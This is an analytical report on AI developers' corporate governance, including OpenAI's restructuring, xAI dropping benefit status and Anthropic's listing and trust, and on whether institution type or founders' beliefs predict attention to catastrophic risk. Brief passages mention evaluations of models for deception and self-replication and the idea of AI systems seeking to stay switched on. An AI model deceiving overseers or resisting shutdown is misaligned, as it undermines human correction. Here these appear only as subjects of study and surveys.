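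The ruling left OpenAI's structure in place without deciding whether its leaders had betrayed the mission. It also shows why it matters who can enforce a purpose. Musk's claim failed because he waited until 2024 to complain about a change he knew about, or should have known about, years earlier. The attorneys general were able to intervene before the next change.

### xAI drops its benefit status

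Musk's AI company, xAI, had the weakest of these protections and kept it for the shortest time. He incorporated it in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's equivalent of Delaware's public benefit corporation. In February 2024, he first sued OpenAI, alleging that it had departed from its public mission. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had given up its benefit corporation status by May 2024.

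SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, bought xAI in February 2026 and listed its own shares in June, raising $75 billion according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). xAI went from a private benefit corporation to part of an ordinary listed company in about three years. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* notes that the SpaceX listing concentrated power with Musk.

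xAI's benefit status does not seem to have prevented anything. It had no nonprofit owner whose consent Musk needed, and the shareholders who could vote to adopt the status could also vote to drop it. OpenAI spent about a year negotiating with two states over its structure, while xAI's change went largely unnoticed until journalists checked the company's records. If we treated both companies as having "a public-benefit form" in 2023, we would miss the difference between a purpose that the owners can delete and one that they need outside permission to change.

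### Anthropic lists its shares

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and set up the company as a public benefit corporation in 2021. Its stated purpose is to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. They later added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. The number of directors the trust could appoint grew in stages to a majority of the board.

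That majority was less secure than it looked. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), which describes the company just before its listing, counted four of the seven board seats as the trust's. One of the four had been empty since May, and Anthropic's charter let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties. With three directors on each side, Amodei could have outvoted the trust's directors with the support of the other two. The trust's governing agreement was also unpublished, so outsiders could not tell how easily shareholders might change or dissolve the trust.

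Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November 2026 increased its founders' formal control. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares seven drafts of the company's filing and finds no founder share in the first. A later draft added one, which the seven co-founders hold jointly. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the public version of that filing, gives this share 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors whom the trust doesn't choose.

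HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* describes a further limit on the trust. The trust nominates the seventh director but cannot appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control. The table compares the two arrangements.

| Who chooses the director | Before the listing | After the listing |
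|---|---|---|
| The trust alone | 4 seats, 1 of them vacant | 3 seats |
| The trust, with the nominating committee's consent | None | 1 seat |
| Holders of common stock | 2 seats, held by Dario and Daniela Amodei | 3 seats, with the founders holding 50.1% of the vote |
| Holders of preferred stock (outside investors) | 1 seat | None |

Outside investors have lost their reserved seat, and the founders can now decide who fills three seats and probably block an appointment to a fourth. The trust still has a majority if it and the founders agree on the seventh director, but otherwise it can be sure of only three seats. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, will sit on the nominating committee under a Nasdaq exemption for companies with a controlling shareholder.

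thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, goes further and reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. He also thinks that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The directors it has appointed support this view to some extent. They are Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix, Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. All three have experience of running large organisations, but none made his career in AI safety. Narasimhan and Liddell nevertheless make up the board's new safety and risk committee.

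The trust also has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It would have to persuade or replace directors first. After what happened at OpenAI, the trustees would probably consider whether staff would leave with the chief executive.

### Does a listing weaken the mission?

The new structure makes it hard for stock market investors to use their votes to push the company away from its mission. Buyers of the listed shares cannot outvote either the founders or the trust. Amazon and Google each own stakes worth more than $100 billion, but most strategic partners hold shares with no general voting rights. If the founders can't reach a majority among themselves, their votes are cast in the same proportions as everyone else's.

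Founder control protects whatever the founders want, which may or may not be safety. Investors sometimes press for more caution than managers do. The Straits Times reports that Meta resisted shareholder activists who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, and that in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue. In this case, founder control reduced outside pressure that favoured safety.

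A listing also makes the public benefit easier to enforce in one respect. Shareholders of a private company must together hold 2% of its stock before they can sue over the directors' balancing duty. At the offering price of $83, Anthropic's outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion, so 2% would be $22 billion. Now that Anthropic is listed, shareholders need only $2 million of stock to sue, or about 24,000 shares at that price. A modest fund that cares about AI safety could afford that, but it would still have to convince a court that the directors had made an indefensible decision.

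Anthropic warns investors that its governance may lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that some investors might therefore pay less for the shares. There was little sign of this, as Anthropic priced the shares above its initial range and they opened 34% above the offer price. Investors may have seen no real conflict between the mission and profit, or may have expected the company to choose profit if one arose.

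The larger financial pressure comes from Anthropic's contracts with suppliers, which bind it under any voting arrangement. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts its commitments at about $895 billion, nearly all for computing, with $70 billion due within a year. The company had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it could cover the first year's payments without releasing another product. It could not pay the rest without enormous growth in revenue.

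On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over training and releasing AI systems, and said that Anthropic would "not bend to either business or political pressure". In his message, carried in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, he argues that the money strengthens the company's resolve. That is plausible, since a company with a year's expenses in the bank can afford a delay, but Anthropic gave up nothing by making the promise. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Boston 25 News that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes expensive.

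### What a legal form can plausibly do

The clearest effect in these histories is on regulators' powers. Because OpenAI began as a charity, the attorneys general of Delaware and California had a charitable purpose to protect when it reorganised. OpenAI had to accept a safety committee with the power to stop releases, regular meetings with California's officials and a court that can settle disputes about the agreement. If it had begun as an ordinary start-up, it could probably have removed a nonprofit overseer without asking the attorneys general. Anthropic has no nonprofit parent, so no attorney general had comparable power over its listing.

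A company's legal form may also influence who joins and who invests. A researcher who wants to get rich quickly and does not care about safety has little reason to prefer a company that warns it may give up profits, but one who worries about catastrophe may find the warning attractive. Anthropic has extended this principle to voting through a class of employee shares that thezvi describes. These shares carry votes on certain special matters and are allocated almost entirely in proportion to the shares employees have pledged to charity. Over several years, small differences in who applies and who stays could change a company's culture even if nobody enforced its charter.

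OpenAI's experience in 2023 shows that a legal form meant to select people loyal to a mission may not select people loyal to the board. Its staff had joined a company with a nonprofit board and a mission to benefit humanity, yet nearly all of them signed a letter opposing that board after it fired Sam Altman. Some may have thought Altman was the better guardian of the mission, and others may have been thinking about their shares. We can't tell from the signatures which motive each person had.

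Public-benefit status also gives legal cover to directors who want to be cautious. The board can delay a profitable product and tell angry shareholders that the law required it to consider other people. This would matter most in a close case, where directors lean towards delay but fear a lawsuit, and it would not restrain directors who want to launch. In 2026, Anthropic's public-benefit status and trust did not prevent it from weakening its pledge to pause dangerous development.

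### Capital rewrites the form

Sceptics can point out that companies have repeatedly changed their protective structures when they needed money. OpenAI added a capped-profit arm in 2019 because donations could not pay for its computing, then removed the cap in 2025 when investors wanted ordinary shares. Its lawyers told the Oakland court that the commercial structure was necessary because advanced AI requires vast funding. DeepMind sold itself before securing its independence. An outsider could infer little about what a company will do next from a structure that lasts only until it becomes inconvenient.

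However, the changes differed between companies. At OpenAI, the cap on investors' profits disappeared, while the rule for safety decisions became stricter on paper. At Anthropic, the listing gave the founders more power and left investors and the trust with less. Only xAI dropped its public-benefit status. We therefore need to know which part of its structure a company changed and who gained from the change.

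Anthropic's fundraising also casts doubt on the claim that protective forms deter investors. The company is a public benefit corporation with a trust that appoints directors, and it raised $141 billion before its listing and another $81 billion in it. It raised much of this during a boom, after its products had started earning billions. OpenAI could not have counted on similar terms in 2019, and as a pure nonprofit it could not have sold shares at all. The need for capital therefore explains why OpenAI created a business with investors, but it is a weaker reason for later trying to remove the nonprofit's control over that business.

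### Founders choose the forms

Anthropic and OpenAI have more elaborate protective structures than the other leading companies, and they also have the two highest grades in the AI Safety Index. Founders' worry about dangerous AI could explain both, so the grades don't show that the structures make the companies more careful. Founders who worry about dangerous AI are more likely to choose a protective structure, and they are also more likely to hire safety researchers, publish frameworks and test their models, whatever their company's charter contains.

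Statisticians call this a selection problem, and a simple equation shows what goes wrong:

observed gap = effect of the form + gap that would have existed anyway

The observed difference in conduct between companies with a protective form and companies without one may not equal the form's effect on the companies that adopted it. To calculate that effect, we would have to know how OpenAI and Anthropic would have behaved as ordinary corporations with the same founders. If the observed difference were one full grade, the form could account for all of it, none of it, or more than all of it if companies with safety-minded founders would have done worse than their rivals without it.

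With hundreds of companies, researchers could compare those whose founders had similar beliefs but chose different legal forms. Only four companies have a relevant history, and three of them are linked through their founders. Musk co-founded OpenAI before he founded xAI, and Anthropic's founders had all worked at OpenAI. Two of the cases do help separate wanting a legal form from having one. DeepMind's leaders sought a protective structure and failed to get it, yet Google DeepMind's grade is only slightly below OpenAI's. xAI started with benefit status and gave it up, and it has a failing grade. Both cases fit the idea that founders' beliefs matter more than legal form, but they also fit other explanations. Google's resources could have made up for DeepMind's missing structure, and xAI's status may have been too weak and brief to have any effect.

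Following one company over time doesn't solve the problem either. OpenAI changed its legal structure in 2019 and again in 2025, but its size, products, staff and competitors also changed. If it became less cautious after 2019, the cause might be the new investors or the discovery that larger models were worth a lot of money.

Changes that outsiders impose are more informative, because the founders did not choose them. The conditions of October 2025 are the closest example, although OpenAI negotiated them and had already adopted some of the practices. They also suggest a more direct test than comparing grades. If the Safety and Security Committee blocked a release that managers wanted and the company's risk thresholds allowed, the nonprofit structure would have changed OpenAI's conduct in a way that the managers' beliefs could not explain. Outsiders might never hear about it, because the California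 memorandum requires an annual public report on progress towards the mission but does not require OpenAI to publish the committee's decisions.

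## Do universities and state laboratories pay less attention to catastrophic risk than companies?

Universities and state laboratories now build few of the most capable AI models, but many of their researchers study or test models that companies have built. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's surveys left out that work. Fitzgerald and colleagues concluded in 2020 that academic projects in particular had done relatively little about safety, and they found only three projects based even partly in a government. Both findings describe projects that were trying to build AGI, and such projects are a small part of what universities and governments do with AI.

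### The groups the surveys left out

In 2020, 5 of the 13 purely academic projects (38%) were engaged with safety, compared with 45% of the purely corporate ones. Including the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, the best-known project omitted under the rule, would have raised the academic figure to 6 of 14 (43%) and closed most of the gap.

A centre that exists to make AI safe is engaged with safety by definition, so adding enough of these centres would make any sector look careful, even if no AGI project behaved differently. How careful university AGI projects are and how much universities contribute to AI safety are separate questions, and the answers can differ within one university. The 2020 coders found no position on AGI safety for ACT-R, a project at Carnegie Mellon. Yet Carnegie Mellon has published more AI safety research than any other organisation, at least on a broad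 definition of the subject.

### Who publishes safety research

That ranking comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University that tracks research output. ETO's *AI safety* page covers English-language articles from 2019 to 2024 and credits an article to every organisation that employs one of its authors. ETO ranks organisations but doesn't give totals for academia and industry. Eight organisations appear in both of its top-ten lists, one for all safety articles and the other for the most-cited tenth of articles in each year. The last column is calculated from the other two.

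| Organisation | Safety articles | In the most-cited tenth | Share in the most-cited tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon University | 646 | 126 | 20% |
| Tsinghua University | 588 | 145 | 25% |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | 494 | 83 | 17% |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | 452 | 86 | 19% |
| Stanford University | 445 | 93 | 21% |
| University of California, Berkeley | 412 | 87 | 21% |
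| Google | 363 | 119 | 33% |
| Microsoft | 326 | 86 | 26% |

Universities publish more than companies, but the two companies' articles are more likely to be among the most cited. Citations measure other researchers' attention, though, and a famous employer probably attracts some of it regardless of the work's quality.

The larger problem is that ETO defines safety too broadly for its article count to be a good measure of attention to catastrophic risk. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* describes the definition as "very broad", covering many concepts linked to safety, security and related concerns. ETO trained a machine learning model to find articles that fit. According to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*, the Georgetown researchers deliberately included more than existential risks. As a result, Robert Bosch, which makes car parts and household appliances,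 is eighth in ETO's list of the ten most prolific companies, with 93 articles, while OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear.

Companies also leave much of their work unpublished. ETO's *Documentation* warns that commercial and military research may never appear in open sources, or even be written up. Professors usually publish their safety research because they need papers to advance, whereas a company's safety research may become an internal test that delays a release, which an index of articles would not record.

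Companies have a larger role in a narrower count of safety research. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to classify the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences since 2019. Excluding work on fairness and ordinary reliability, it found 2,328 papers on AI safety, or 4.2% of the total. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

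Staff of Google DeepMind appear on 107 of these papers, OpenAI's on 74 and Anthropic's on 51. DeepMind's staff led only 42 of their 107. Two noncommercial bodies led more, the training programme MATS with 48 and Mila, an academic institute in Montreal, with 46. The attribution rules were more generous to noncommercial bodies, so the order at the top means little. Company staff often work on papers that somebody else leads, as DeepMind's did on the other 65. Such papers do not always belong to one sector, for example when a doctoral student has a supervisor at DeepMind.

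Most of the growth in safety papers has come from outside the organisations that specialise in safety. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers were linked to a safety organisation or funder that the project tracked. In 2026, only 150 of 954 were. Many of the others presumably come from ordinary university departments, though the project tracked too few organisations to give a total for academia.

Even this narrower definition covers more than catastrophic risk. Of the papers, 657 are about interpretability and another 457 are about training models to follow human intentions. Only 101 are about testing for dangerous capabilities, scheming and deception, control of untrustworthy models, or biological risk. Interpretability could help to prevent a catastrophe, but researchers can also study it out of curiosity. The count also misses the reports and blog posts in which safety researchers, including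 those at companies, publish much of their work, because it covers only accepted conference papers.

Neither count supports the old view that hardly anyone at universities works on safety. But because universities employ many people, the counts don't show that the average academic pays more attention to safety than the average company researcher. ETO estimated that safety made up only about 2% of all AI research between 2018 and 2023, so a university can publish more safety articles than any other institution while nearly all of its AI researchers work on something else.

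### What researchers believe, by employer

Papers also don't fully show what researchers believe, because they can worry about a danger and still work on something else. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers directly about catastrophic risk four times. It invites people who have published at leading AI conferences or journals, a group that includes both academic and corporate researchers.

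The main question is how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered in 2023 gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. In the same study, the audience of a public event at Harvard answered an adapted version of the question. Their median answer was between 40% and 60%, so a self-selected group on a campus can differ greatly from academic researchers.

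AI Impacts collected answers to the latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the main figures. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 of them. The median had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave the worst outcomes at least a 10% chance. Seventy-two percent wanted more or much more research on AI safety.

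These figures combine academic and corporate researchers. The closest thing to a comparison is in AI Impacts' *FAQ* about the 2023 survey. To test whether people who recognised the organisers were distorting the results, AI Impacts looked at several groups separately, apparently including industry and academia, and found a median of at least 5% in each. This means that neither sector had a majority who thought the risk was negligible. But 5% is only a lower bound, so one sector's median could still have been twice the other's.

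The sample is also weakest for frontier companies, which matter most to this comparison. AI Impacts thinks the sample probably includes too few of their researchers, because these companies now publish less in the conferences and journals from which it draws names. The company researchers it does reach have employers that still let them publish, and they may hold different views from colleagues who work on unreleased models.

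*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports results by sector. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference. The 111 who replied rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings for the five statements closest to this section's question.

| Statement (paraphrased) | Academics | Industry | Safety researchers |
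|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 3.95 | 3.71 | 4.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.57 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 3.18 | 2.93 | 1.86 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.29 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.29 | 1.86 | 2.14 |

Academics look slightly more worried than industry respondents on the first two statements and slightly less worried on the other three, but all of these gaps are small enough to be chance. Field says that 16.3% of respondents worked in industry, which would be 18 of the 111. However, every industry average is a multiple of 1/14, so probably only 14 industry respondents answered these questions. With so few, the standard error of each gap is roughly a third of a point, and every gap is under half a point.

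The clear difference is between safety researchers and everyone else. The averages suggest that the sample included only seven safety researchers, most of them recruited through one fellowship in Cambridge, but the gap on the second statement is so large that it would probably remain in a larger, more varied sample. The size of the gap is unsurprising, because people who take up safety research are usually worried already. What someone works on predicts their view of catastrophe much better than whether a university or a company employs them.

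Field suggests that unfamiliarity explains some of the scepticism. For example, 70% of the academics knew at most the name of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. The least concerned respondents were the least familiar with such ideas. This fits the old argument that academic training rewards other subjects. But it doesn't show that teaching academics about the idea would worry them, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about it.

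Many researchers can also be concerned about catastrophe without ranking it first. In a 2025 study, O'Donovan and colleagues asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, and only 3% named existential risk, according to Portfolio. This is compatible with AI Impacts' results, because a researcher can put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and still mention misinformation first. In AI Impacts' own latest survey, 83% were substantially or extremely concerned about AI making false information easier to spread, compared with 46% about powerful AI with badly set goals. AI Impacts criticises the larger study for its 4% response rate and for a less transparent choice of whom to invite. The 3% figure covers all respondents, so it doesn't show whether academics or company researchers give the danger higher priority.

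### Soldiers, grants and two Chinese institutes

The 2020 survey includes a few projects relevant to governments, but no opinion data on them. Nine of its 72 projects had military connections. Six were at least partly in American universities: ACT-R, CLARION, Leabra, LIDA, Sigma and Soar. The others were Cyc, a Texas company's product, and two groups at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state organisation that runs research institutes across China.

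Most of the American military connections were grants for basic science from agencies such as DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and the Office of Naval Research. But Cyc's developers had worked for defence agencies on problems such as analysing terrorism, and Soar's spin-off company heavily advertised military applications. Fitzgerald and colleagues call these uses largely tactical, meaning they would improve what armed forces already do. They found no public sign of a military pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes.

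One project on the 2017 list was based in a defence laboratory, Singapore's DSO National Laboratories, but it appeared to be inactive by 2020, after its leader had left. No project on the 2020 list was based in a military organisation, though Fitzgerald and colleagues acknowledge that a secret one could exist.

The three projects that the coders classed as governmental are also weak evidence of how states would treat safety. FLOWERS, which France's national computing institute shares with an engineering school, was active on safety. The other two, the Chinese Academy's China Brain Project and Research Center for Brain-Inspired Intelligence, had both collaborated with the Chinese Academy of Military Medical Sciences. The coders found no position on safety for either, but they searched mainly in English, and a Chinese state institute has little reason to explain its views on AGI safety in English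 on its website.

Officials' opinions are hard to measure, but a recent American survey suggests that people with a background in national security are at least somewhat concerned about catastrophic risk from AI. In September, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) announced that a majority of respondents put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. The respondents included former under secretaries and retired senior officers, who can speak more freely than people in office but no longer make the decisions. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these risks, supported the survey.

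### State-backed laboratories in China

Neither of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' two AGI projects mentioned safety in 2020, yet the Academy ranks third in the world in ETO's count of safety articles, with 494. This is in large part because it publishes so much. ETO's *The state of global AI research* credits it with nearly 20,000 AI articles between 2017 and 2022, more than any other organisation. The two counts don't cover exactly the same period, but if the Academy's output has not fallen since, safety makes up at most about 2.5% of its AI research. That is close to the 2% for the world as a whole, so the Academy's attention to safety seems about average.

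Chinese safety research is growing quickly from a low base. In ETO's count, the number of articles with Chinese authors rose by 365% between 2019 and 2024, compared with 66% for American ones. Chinese articles made up only 12% of the total, compared with 21% for the United States, but ETO leaves out work published only in Chinese. Tsinghua, a public university, has more articles in the most-cited 10% than any other organisation.

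Shanghai AI Laboratory is a more useful case because it trains its own large models, the Intern series, with backing from the Shanghai government. In July 2025 it published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. The framework sets "red lines" for outcomes that developers should never allow and "yellow lines" as early warnings. It covers both deliberate misuse and loss of control.

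The laboratory also released test results for a range of Chinese and foreign models. The tests covered help with cyberattacks and with biological and chemical weapons, the ability to manipulate people, and signs of deception and self-replication. No model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and the testers could not rule out that most had also crossed it for biological and chemical risks. The results are now more than a year old, and the laboratory set the lines itself, but few developers had published such broad tests of other organisations' models.

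None of the three Chinese companies in the AI Safety Index had published a comparable framework by June 2026, though all three signed domestic safety commitments in December 2024. The state-backed laboratory was therefore ahead of the private developers on written rules for extreme risks, the reverse of what the 2020 categories would have suggested.

The comparison is limited because it sets one laboratory against three companies, and the laboratory had a co-author whose whole purpose is AI safety. Publishing research is also a large part of the laboratory's work, whereas a company gains little from describing when it would withhold a product. A framework is a promise, and the laboratory's has faced less commercial pressure than Anthropic's or OpenAI's because the laboratory has not had to choose publicly between its red lines and a model that earns billions. State backing can bring other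 pressures, such as a ministry's demand for a national champion, but outsiders would struggle to detect them.

### Governments as testers

Outside China, the main government bodies concerned with advanced AI do not build it. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, and Japan established one in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes these three as technical government institutions with no regulatory powers. They mainly evaluate companies' models, testing them for dangerous capabilities such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. They also do research, help develop standards and cooperate with one another.

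The British and American AI safety institutes had very different resources. Britain had committed about £100 million until 2030, while the American institute had $10 million for 2024 and 2025 and around a dozen staff. The British institute is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The European Union's AI Office also evaluates models, but it has much stronger powers because it enforces the EU's AI Act.

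The 2020 survey would have excluded all of these bodies for the same reason it excluded the Berkeley centre. A new edition could therefore find almost no governments engaged with AGI safety, even though several employ specialists to test for catastrophic risks. The institutes' attention does not replace a developer's, because an institute without regulatory powers can report that a model is dangerous but must rely on the company, or on another part of government, to act. Araujo and colleagues also note a worry that the institutes' close relationship with industry might affect their impartiality.

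China had no clear equivalent at the time. Its AI Safety Network brought together several organisations, but Araujo and colleagues found little government involvement and could not tell whether the network had contributed to the projects on its website. This makes Shanghai AI Laboratory more unusual, because it both builds models and tests other developers' models. An American observer would expect a company to do the first job and a government institute to do the second.

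Almost none of the developers of the most capable models are academic, and the government ones are mainly a few Chinese laboratories, which also work with universities and companies. The labels "academic" and "government" describe other kinds of AI work much better. A new survey could keep them if it recorded separately whether each institution builds advanced AI, studies its safety or tests other people's models. Carnegie Mellon would then count as a builder because of ACT-R and as a leading source of safety research, with no need to average the two.

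## Do the beliefs and networks of founders and staff predict more than type?

If founders' fears help determine a company's charter, they may also determine its stated goals and safety work. On this rival explanation, a project takes catastrophic risk seriously when its founders, funders and staff already did, and its institution type adds little to the prediction.

Writers often conflate two versions of the explanation. In the belief version, people who have concluded that AI could cause a catastrophe will act on that conclusion wherever they work. In the network version, people adopt the practices of their friends, former colleagues and funders, whether or not they share their fears about AI.

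### How worried people influence a project

Founders have the most direct influence, because they choose the first research topics and the first employees. Shane Legg discussed the dangers of superintelligent machines in his 2008 doctoral thesis, two years before he co-founded DeepMind. In a 2011 interview he called AI his number one risk for the century.

Donors and early investors can attach conditions to their money. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, promised OpenAI $30 million, and the foundation's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. The foundation has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money. Elon Musk told Vanity Fair the same year that he had invested in DeepMind to keep an eye on AI rather than to earn a return. But an investor without a board seat has little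 influence, and even a board seat gives much less influence once a project raises far more money elsewhere. Microsoft eventually committed more than 400 times as much to OpenAI as the foundation had.

Recruitment can spread concern about safety without anyone requiring it. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that many prominent safety researchers credit the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with drawing them into the field. Donors close to effective altruism also pay for much of the training, including MATS, a programme whose applications rose about twentyfold in three years. Alex Altair, who was recruiting for a small research team, told Transformer that hiring someone he already knew was much easier than vetting a stranger. If managers at AI companies think the same way, a company whose first employees came from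 this community will keep hiring from it.

Some of the people who check the companies' work come from the same community. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, has a founder and several researchers who came from leading AI companies, and it has hired people from funders and career advisers linked to effective altruism. Transformer describes these ties as a groupthink risk. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, so this criticism comes from inside the network.

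Employees can also protest or leave. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) attributes the successes of AI researchers' activism to a shared culture and to the bargaining power that comes from scarce skills. But employees can use this power for any purpose, and OpenAI's staff used it in 2023 to defeat the board. They may also care more about other issues than about catastrophe. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in solidarity with Anthropic* counted almost 400 Google signatures on a 2026 letter about military uses of AI. That is about twice the number of Google employees who had signed a letter about slowing AI down when it launched later that year.

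### A study of the AI safety community

Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the social effects of technology at the University of California, Los Angeles, led the best-known research on this network. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), she and her colleagues argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the far future have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge.

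Ahmed's team began its research in 2022 by looking at grants from the FTX Future Fund, a charity set up by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. Ahmed explained on the philosophy podcast Overthink, in the episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, that the team used the grants to find out who worked on AI safety. The team then examined web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the result as an ethnography, a close description of how a group lives and works.

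Ahmed and colleagues find that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. In their imagined example, a computer science student joins a group that reads books like Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, then takes a job building language models and reads safety papers from the community's forums in the evenings. The employer now has someone on staff who worries about catastrophe, though it may not have looked for such a person. Ahmed told Overthink that most members of the community came from computer science, engineering, statistics and mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics, and that they often built on forum posts that nobody had peer reviewed.

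People in a network don't always share its beliefs, though. In Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed recalled that people wearing effective altruist merchandise had told her they liked the community but didn't agree with all of its ideas. Some computer science professors used FTX money to get out of teaching for a semester without asking what the donor wanted to promote.

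The study shows that the network exists and how it renews itself, but it was not designed to show that the network makes companies careful. It does not compare companies with many network members to companies with few. It also starts with people who received money from one donor, which makes the community look more unified because those people are connected by definition.

Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, cites the study but objects to dismissing the community as insular. Its members live in many countries, work in fields from biology to law, and differ in how much they stand to gain or lose from AI. The objection is fair, though people in different countries can still read the same forum and apply to the same foundation. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* accepts the description and proposes that, if the community relies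 too heavily on trust and reputation, its members should publish enough for outsiders to check their claims.

The network has probably also become less important since 2022. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a study of the field's funding and publications, finds that government funding overtook philanthropic funding around 2023. Most safety papers at the main conferences now have no known link to a specialist safety organisation or funder. A tie to this community was once a good way to identify people who worried about AI, but many people who worry about it now have no such tie.

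### Founders and chief scientists compared

The three companies with the highest grades in the AI Safety Index, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all had founders who had already written about AI's dangers. Legg was one of these founders. Another, Sam Altman, wrote on his blog in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic, co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with four others in 2016. That paper sets aside the most extreme scenarios, so it is better evidence of concern about accidents than about extinction.

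The philosopher Émile P. Torres told Hendrix that DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all emerged from one family of movements, which includes transhumanism and effective altruism. Torres argues that the profit motive explains at most half of what these companies do, and that without these movements hardly anyone would be talking about AGI. This shared origin may explain why the companies exist, but it can't explain why they now differ.

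xAI is the awkward case. By 2014 Musk was warning that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and in 2015 he gave $10 million for research on making it safe. When he announced xAI in 2023, its adviser was Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with extinction risk. The company therefore had a worried founder and a tie to the safety community, yet it has a failing grade. Neither was enough to produce a well-regarded safety programme.

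Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who led its AI research for years, held the opposite view. He told The Wall Street Journal in 2024 that talk of an existential threat was "complete B.S." Meta nevertheless published a framework for managing catastrophic risks in February 2025, while he was still there. Either the company did not need its chief scientist's agreement or it was responding to outside pressure, such as the promise it had made in Seoul. In July 2025 Meta appointed Shengjia Zhao, formerly of OpenAI, as chief scientist of its new superintelligence laboratory, and LeCun announced his departure that November. The Index reviewers later noticed a change in Meta's attitude to extreme risk. This fits the idea that new people bring their concerns with them, but Meta reorganised much else at the same time.

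Ben Goertzel's example shows that fear may not be necessary for engaging with safety either. In a 2010 essay, he explained why he rejected the "scary idea" that an AGI would probably destroy humanity unless its designers had proved it safe. His OpenCog project still counted as active on safety in 2020. Someone can work on making AGI benevolent because they want it to turn out well, without thinking that disaster is likely otherwise.

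For the nine companies in the Index, founders' beliefs predict scores better than ownership does. The four companies whose founders warned early about AI risk, including xAI, average 1.90, compared with 0.77 for the other five. This grouping accounts for about half of the variation in scores, while whether a company is listed or private accounts for almost none. But the grouping was easy to choose once the scores were known, and the organisation that runs the Index belongs to the same network as these founders. Its co-founder Jaan Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first funding round.

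### Who signed the letters

Open letters give a rough view of opinion inside companies. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023, is a single sentence that places the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, signed it, but LeCun did not. Many signatories were academics or public figures, so the list is a poor guide to what the companies' employees thought.

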